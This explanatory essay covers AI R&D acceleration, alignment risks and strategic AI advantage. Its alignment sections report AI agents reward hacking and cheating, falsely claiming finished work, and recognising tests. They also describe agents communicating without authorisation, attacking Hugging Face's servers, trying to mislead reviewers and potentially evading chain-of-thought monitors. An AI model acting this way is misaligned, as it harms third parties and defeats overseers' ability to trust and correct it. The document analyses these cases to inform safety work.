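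Staff surveys give the largest estimates of AI's effect on productivity, but they are the weakest evidence. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says one natural meaning of this is that the company would be equally well off without AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers such a gain very unlikely. By October, staff were reporting a gain of about twelvefold, double what they had said a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

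METR gave the October answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them, and because a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

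People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with and without AI tools. They expected AI to cut their working time by about a quarter. Ferra.ru's *ИИ замедлил опытных разработчиков при работе с привычным кодом* reports that they took 19% longer with it and still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Much of the extra time went on checking and correcting the AI's suggestions. The tools are now obsolete, so the slowdown isn't evidence about current ones, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

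OpenAI got a better estimate by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, so this estimate is also only an opinion, but it is far smaller than a twelvefold gain.

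### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most informative evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

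METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing all its evidence, METR estimated a speed-up of about two for well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Several other calculations give lower figures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Anthropic published figures of 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) and at least 1.5 in September's card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models.

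| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |

Given the third row, Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues. A company that starts behind can copy what works elsewhere, and its progress will slow once it is in front. METR offers two other explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The baseline is also uncertain, because Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

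It is harder to establish how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other causes were important when it began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam, though their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed.

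Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the 80% figure still rests on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

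The investigation showed that Anthropic was already close to its own warning threshold of two years of progress in one year. A document that Anthropic published in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold.

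### Results in science

AI's most striking results outside AI research are in mathematics. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that AI helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. In *AI #196*, an issue of his newsletter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the much larger claim that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

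He reports that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof and so rule out gaps in the reasoning. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend and that the proof doesn't rely on unwarranted assumptions, which is easier when the proof is shorter. A newsletter is weak evidence for a result this important, and it would be unwise to base an argument on it.

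Even if every such result holds up, a list of successes does not show how often AI succeeds. When OpenAI published examples of GPT-5 helping scientists, it acknowledged that it had selected them, that they were not a systematic sample, and that the model sometimes invented citations and plausible-looking proofs. Evidence from AI research is also mixed. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

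*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) summarises an analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.8 times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.6%, and follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22%.

The first pair of figures probably overstates how much AI helps a given scientist, because productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The second pair is a reason not to measure progress by counting papers, since three papers on a crowded topic may add fewer new ideas than one on a neglected topic.

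### Firms and the national accounts

Studies of individual workers show clear but uneven gains. Oettl lists a 15% rise in productivity in customer support, a 56% gain in speed for programmers using GitHub Copilot, and a 40% gain among workers whose tasks were within AI's abilities. When tasks fell outside those abilities, workers with AI did worse. The least experienced workers gained most in the customer support and Copilot studies. These experiments tested tools much weaker than today's. They also measured single tasks, and a firm that writes code faster still has to decide what to build, test it, and find customers.

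Employment figures suggest that AI has affected programmers' jobs, but the evidence is not conclusive. Crane and Soto, at the Federal Reserve, estimate that the United States has about 500,000 fewer coders than it would have if the trend from before large language models had continued. The number of coders has not fallen, but its growth has slowed markedly, and early-career programmers have fared very differently from senior ones. The estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without AI, and hiring could have slowed for other reasons.

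National productivity statistics are too coarse to detect gains of this size. If every programmer worked 56% faster, the same software would take 36% less work. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so the saving would be at most 0.7% of output. Spread over five years, that adds 0.14 percentage points a year to growth, which is less than productivity growth normally varies from year to year. Building data centres also counts as output immediately, whether or not the AI inside them later makes anyone more productive, so a rise in total output is weak evidence that research has sped up.

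The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Oettl concludes that gains arrive after firms reorganise, and thinks most firms are still adding AI to their existing ways of working. Flat national figures are therefore weak evidence against a large effect later, but fairly good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, since growth of 30% a year would be obvious.

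### Which observations would separate the forecasts?

Forecasters who expect a fast acceleration mostly extend the laboratory trends. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extrapolates Anthropic's figures and projects that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. The AI Futures Project's original scenario, *AI 2027*, projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. The project has since revised its forecasts, and Naam calculates that the original figures are more than 100 times the 80% horizon on real work.

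Forecasts of acceleration inside the companies have also been too low. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. A doubling within about a year makes that estimate look too low, though METR's finding concerns benchmark scores at one company and does not refute the forecast.

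It would be most useful to know whether Anthropic's pace of progress keeps increasing. A one-off improvement in tools could double the pace and leave it there, while a self-sustaining acceleration would push it past three times the old rate without faster growth in staff, chips or spending. If the pace stayed at double the old rate, the further progress by the end of 2027 would equal two years' progress at the old rate. If it doubled again during the year, the total would be about 2.9 years' worth. Even after a year, that difference could be hard to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's.

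Comparing companies would help test the catch-up explanation. If Anthropic was only closing a gap, its progress should slow as it takes the lead, and the figure for all developers should stay well below two. OpenAI has published how its models' ability to predict text has improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. A shared measure like this would be harder to distort than a survey, but a model that predicts text well is not necessarily good at research.

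Success on real tasks would show whether benchmark gains carry over. If the fast view is right, the 80% horizon at OpenAI and Google will soon start to rise steeply from its present 9 to 16 minutes, and models will begin to design evaluations that METR's researchers want to use. If both stay roughly where they are through 2027 while benchmark scores keep climbing, Naam's interpretation will look much stronger. METR saw no shortage of chips, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

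None of this would show how quickly the rest of the economy will change. Early signs of that change would be more finished products per programmer and lower costs in industries that buy AI rather than build it, and both could appear well after changes in the laboratories.

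## Why do more capable agents need better alignment?

Chan and colleagues note that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. People can tolerate this because they can usually find and repair the damage. But if AI did most research, many thousands of agents would work at once on long projects with access to company computers, and few people would be able to check the results. A flaw that wastes an afternoon today could then corrupt the next generation of AI or harm people outside the company.

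### How training produces unintended goals

An AI system acquires its goals through training rather than having developers write them in. A "goal" here means an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about, and does not imply feelings or consciousness. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

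The score an agent is trained to maximize is only a stand-in for what its developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it gets more elaborate as systems become more capable. In a recent case at OpenAI, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

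Even with a perfect grader, an agent could learn the wrong goal, because two goals can produce the same behaviour in every training situation and different behaviour later. Suppose agents train in teams, and every message they receive comes from a teammate. "Cooperate with teammates" and "cooperate with any agent that leaves a message" earn the same scores, so training cannot favour the goal the developers intended. OpenAI believes something like this happened in 2026, when agents it meant to work alone began to look for ways to communicate. It thinks they did so because it trains some other agents to share work.

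Scheming is the most worrying case. A scheming system pursues a hidden objective and behaves well in training because its developers would correct bad behavior. Its scores could match an honest system's, so more training of the same kind might not remove the objective. Developers would have to find situations in which a schemer and an honest system act differently, but a capable schemer would behave well in any situation that looked like a test.

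### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had reduced their safeguards and intended the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

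Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked. Most agents already had the required answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

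Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but went ahead anyway. One hesitated until another agent told it to proceed and gave it six minutes. OpenAI names four causes: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Developers want agents to score well, keep trying and cooperate, but these agents took those tendencies further than anyone wanted.

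An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

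One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. The attack is much better evidence that a company can lose track of what its agents are doing for weeks than of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. It is poor evidence of the latter because these agents had reduced safeguards and instructions to hack something.

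### Why the same flaw costs more

Longer tasks give a flaw more chances to matter. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious lapse at each step, the chance of at least one lapse is about 0.1% in a ten-step task and 39% in a 5,000-step task.

An agent with wider access can do more harm when it misbehaves. A chatbot that cheats gives someone a wrong answer, but a research agent may be able to edit code, use passwords and start training runs, so the same habit could damage other people's systems or alter the model that will replace it.

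Capable agents also take on work that people cannot check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but in real research nobody knows in advance which problems have no solution. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to spot mistakes in it.

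Finally, a capable model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. But suppose a model misbehaved in 10% of real tasks and never in a test it recognised. Testers would measure a rate of about 6% if it recognised 41% of tests, and 0.1% if it recognised 99%.

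This makes good results harder to interpret. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI measured it with its own test. OpenAI also acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

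Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. An expert cited by Fortune (2026) said this was one of the only ways to work out what had happened in July. But Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI says Astra-class models could evade its monitors, though it bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to try to do so. It has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text and finds Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

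Astra may therefore behave better than its predecessor while giving people less evidence to judge its behavior by. Forkast reports that monitoring actions alone works better on Astra than it did on GPT-5.6 Sol, which partly makes up for this. However, actions can reveal a harmful plan only after the agent has started carrying it out.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and each does 20 tasks a day, for a total of 600,000 daily tasks. Even a rate of one serious violation per 100,000 tasks would mean six violations a day. To get down to one a year, the company would need a rate of one per 219 million tasks, which is almost 2,200 times lower.

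A low violation rate is hard to confirm because it takes many tests. If an agent completes n independent tests without a violation, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

| Violations per task | Violations by 30,000 agents | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Time for all 30,000 agents to run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 a day | 300,000 | Half a day |
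| 1 in 18 million | About 1 a month | 55 million | 3 months |
| 1 in 219 million | 1 a year | 657 million | 3 years |

A thousand test runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 330. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real work and the model behaves the same when it recognises a test.

Copies of one model share its flaws, so a situation that misleads one copy may mislead thousands at once. Six violations a day from agents working separately might be manageable, but 2,190 in one day might not be, even if there were no more that year and the average was therefore the same. In July, the agents also recruited one another. Anthropic's own research found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents do.

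### What speed adds

Safety researchers study the system they have when they start. If a year's worth of progress took a month, a three-month study would be three years' worth of progress out of date by the time it was published. Its findings might still hold, but checking them would take more time.

Faster development also means that AI advances further before people notice a problem. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs of unauthorised activity at OpenAI in late May and the alert on 19 July that led investigators to the attack. If AI were developing twelve times faster, it would have made almost two years of progress at today's pace in that time. Competition could further reduce the time available for checking.

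People usually learn to manage a technology by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this method will be too slow when technology advances so quickly. An added difficulty with alignment is that the first serious mistake with a very capable system could be irreversible.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

The main hope is that whatever speeds up AI development will also speed up safety work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether models that help build their successors can also help align them. If they can, the small number of human specialists would no longer limit the pace of alignment research.

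The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done partly at Anthropic. It covers ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to reduce it in a small open model. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results.

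Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero, however much it improved on the others. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further study kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for comparison. After an average of 6.4 hours, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers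 closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

That comparison favours the agents. The people got one attempt and no feedback, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Comparing costs is more useful. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips on which they trained models, while eight hours of one human researcher cost $1,200.

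In an experiment closer to what an AI company would need, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had received some alignment training before this, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

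The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The methods might also harm abilities the researchers did not measure. Agents have no tests to improve on for new or rare failures. Some serious failures may appear only in work that lasts for days, so each experiment would be slow and capability could advance faster than alignment.

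AI can already do useful alignment research when people have defined the failure and built a way to measure it, but that doesn't mean it can find failures nobody has thought of yet.

### Who checks the automated researchers?

People seem to need aligned AI before they can rely on AI for alignment research, because a scheming system could corrupt its successors and hide the evidence that they were unsafe.

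Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no system schemes. Someone must combine all the research into an overall estimate of how safe the next system is, with no known answer to check it against. Researchers cannot deploy a dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and weaker models, then judge how much these reveal about the next system.

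Errors may also be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Training agents on human approval does not correct the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may make errors that no person would think to look for, or rely on arguments that no person can follow. They can also produce far more work than people have time to review.

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when researchers combine evidence from several studies. Suppose the chance that a new system is scheming starts at 50%, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one study, it falls only to 33%. Agents with the same training can easily share an assumption that none of them examines.

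Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or about one in 41. Most of these agents had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the check may share some of the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the tests.

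One reply is to move in small steps, with each system helping to assess a successor only slightly more capable than itself. This makes each judgement easier but requires many of them. If each of 50 steps is 99% likely to be sound, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is about 61%.

Another answer is that people can often check work they could not have done themselves. They can run a proposed training method and measure the result without trusting whoever suggested it, as Chen and colleagues did. Developers can also assume that the automated researchers may be untrustworthy, limit their access, and monitor their work. These are good answers for research with measurable results, but they leave open how far to trust the measurements.

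For harder judgements, researchers hope that AI trained on questions people can check will do equally well on questions they can't. They also hope to break hard judgements into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate until the dispute narrows to a single point that a person can decide. Bowkis and colleagues consider both approaches promising but see a serious gap in each. The first has no direct way to measure success on the questions people can't check, and existing debate methods don't handle pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

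Human scientists make undetected errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. The realistic alternative to flawed AI research may be human research that arrives too late. The risk of delay is a strong reason to use AI to run experiments and find faults, but a much weaker reason to let AI decide whether its successor is safe, because a mistake there could pass to every later system.

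### Would capable agents seek power?

An AI might seek power because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. So a capable agent with nearly any long-term goal would have some reason to gather resources and resist correction, even if nobody trained it to.

The July attack supports a modest version of this claim. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. But they did this to pass a test. The agents also coordinated poorly, getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to pause.

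Sceptics can fairly object that the argument describes what would be useful to an agent with a long-term goal, but doesn't show that training produces such agents. A system that developers reward for finishing limited tasks may have no goal that lasts beyond them. Even if most imaginable goals would favour seeking power, the goals that training produces might not, because they aren't a random sample. This objection will weaken, though, if companies train agents to pursue objectives for weeks or months, as anyone who wants to automate research has reason to do.

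A separate doubt is whether intelligence would bring power quickly. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that an agent also needs knowledge, which often requires slow experiments, and control, meaning the ability and permission to act. In his model, an agent tests one idea at a time, and a fraction r of the ideas are productive. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the agent picks a productive idea, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of success on each test is

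β + (1 − β)r

A perfect chooser (β = 1) can therefore be at most ten times as fast as an agent with β = 0.1, and only about five times as fast if a tenth of the ideas are productive. Required approvals narrow the gap further, cutting a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold in one simulation of purely digital work.

The ceiling is low because a smarter agent in the model chooses better ideas but cannot test them faster, run many tests at once or design one experiment that replaces several. Luuk also assumes misuse and asks how quickly it could lead to disaster, so his argument is about the speed of a takeover, not whether an agent would attempt one. He concludes persuasively that limits on access matter at least as much as limits on intelligence. He accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

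An AI takeover is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely. The case for better alignment doesn't depend on that risk, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to get a passing score.

### Aligned with whom?

If an agent's operator wants to seize power, the agent can do exactly what the operator intends and still be disastrous for everyone else. Better alignment with the operator then increases the danger, because a would-be dictator needs obedient agents even more than a research laboratory does.

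Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of government would reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed. Developers could train agents to refuse illegal orders, but they would have to decide whose law counts, and whoever controlled the training could later remove this behavior.

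Even if AI had good intentions, people would still disagree about how to share new wealth, which weapons to forbid and what they owe to digital minds, if such minds turn out to matter morally. An aligned superintelligence might help with these questions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some of them will arise before it exists. Some solutions are also available only before then. For instance, rivals have a reason to agree to share power while they do not know which of them will control the most capable AI, but the eventual winner may no longer have that reason.

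## Could one state's lead in AI become decisive?

A deal to share power, made before anyone knows which state will lead, is worthwhile only if one state's lead could become decisive. A leading state might achieve this by disarming its rivals, outgrowing them economically, or getting so far ahead in AI research that they can't catch up. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to disarming a rival, while copying and theft could erode a lead in growth or research.

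### What a disarming strike would take

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue opponents while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would let it neutralize those deterrents as well.

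Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. He compared such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. With technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to 20 or 30 years of progress at the earlier pace.

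Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports, at most, a claim of dominance in non-nuclear war. Aschenbrenner also expects the leading state to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, using better sensors, mouse-sized drones that sabotage weapons on the ground, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

On an 80,000 Hours podcast, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways an attacker could prevent a rival's second strike. It could destroy all the rival's weapons, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop any missiles that survive.

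Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) adds that radar satellites can sometimes see the wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and that lasers in orbit could detect one as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow the submarine. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones can't operate for long, and that a navy can fool sensors by playing recorded submarine sounds underwater.

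The attacker also has to destroy everything at nearly the same moment. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and each attack succeeds or fails independently:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 110 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To have a 99% chance of destroying all 110, the attacker would have to fail no more than about once in 11,000 attempts. Missile defence could make up for some failures, but Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine carrying 200 warheads escaped and the defence stopped 95% of them, 10 would still arrive.

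### Would countermeasures keep up?

James Fearon expects the defender to stay ahead. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, he stresses that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned the first time. An AI could simulate the attack, but nobody could check the simulation's assumptions against a real case. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

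The defender, meanwhile, has many ways to make the problem harder:

- It can multiply decoys and choose routes at random. Even a superintelligence can't predict a coin toss in a closed room without detailed information about the toss.
- It can cut its command systems off from outside networks and use printed code tables to confirm orders.
- It can move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, that an enemy navy cannot enter.
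- If missile defences become nearly perfect, it can deliver bombs in other ways, including underwater drones and devices hidden in the attacker's country. Fearon notes that worry about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Some of these measures would be dangerous in themselves. A bomb hidden abroad, for example, could be stolen or go off by accident.

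Pimpale replies that countermeasures cost money. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles has the cost advantage. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, that advantage would shift to the side building interceptors, and a lagging state could not restore its deterrent simply by building more missiles.

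But Pimpale's example needs a hundredfold cut in price, and he thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would only bring the two prices level. His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, whose direct production costs are 31% to 51% of their spending. Even if research and administration were free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and components. That is possible for some parts, such as a navigation sensor that sells for over $100,000 but contains perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

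Speed may be a more serious problem for Fearon's argument than price, because countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says that the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Sudden progress in AI might create a similar period of vulnerability, and Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff could change the conclusion. But the attacker would also need time to launch a large fleet of satellites, and perhaps tens of thousands of interceptors, in full view of its rival.

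A cyberattack needs much less new hardware, so it is the most likely source of surprise. Lawfare points out that American nuclear weapons are not networked and nobody can hack them directly, though an attacker might reach the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon replies that disabling those systems would work only temporarily, and that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side restored communications.

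### Weapons nobody has thought of

Hendrycks and colleagues allow for "unknown unknowns", breakthroughs that nobody can yet foresee, which are the hardest possibility for Fearon to rule out. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They cite the suggestion that people wondering how a superintelligence might cancel a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

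Fearon warns that we cannot compare policies sensibly if we assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. Racing to build such an AI would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with those powers. These are good reasons not to base a strategy on imagined weapons, but they do not show that such weapons are unlikely. The gorilla comparison, in turn, gives no way to estimate how likely they are.

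The methods people can describe today look inadequate against a large, well-hidden nuclear force whose owner has time to respond. They look more dangerous to a small force, because an attacker would have fewer weapons to find.

States without nuclear weapons have much less protection. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from them, or take marginal territory from a nuclear power that cares less about it than the attacker does. He thinks better surveillance and targeting would probably favour defenders, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. Even so, a state leading in AI that could not conquer China or the United States might dominate most other countries, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to take risks for them.

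### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state could also pull ahead without attacking anyone. Suppose it produces 25% of world output and grows at 25% a year, while all other countries together grow at 3%. Its output starts at one third of theirs, and that ratio grows by about 21% a year (1.25/1.03 ≈ 1.21). Its share of world output passes 50% in just under six years and reaches 90% after about 17.

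Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay, offers a reason why such a gap might arise. Once output can buy AI workers and robots, larger economies may grow faster. Suppose two isolated economies each grow at a rate proportional to their output, and one is twice the size of the other. If they begin at 4% and 2% a year, the larger has 67% of their combined output at the start, 86% after 20 years and 96% after 24. (The formula makes its output infinite in year 25, so the example can't run much longer.)

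Trade weakens this advantage, because countries that trade freely behave more like a single economy. If the leader has 25% of world output and all the other countries trade with one another, their combined economy is larger and outgrows the leader's. The leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them on its own.

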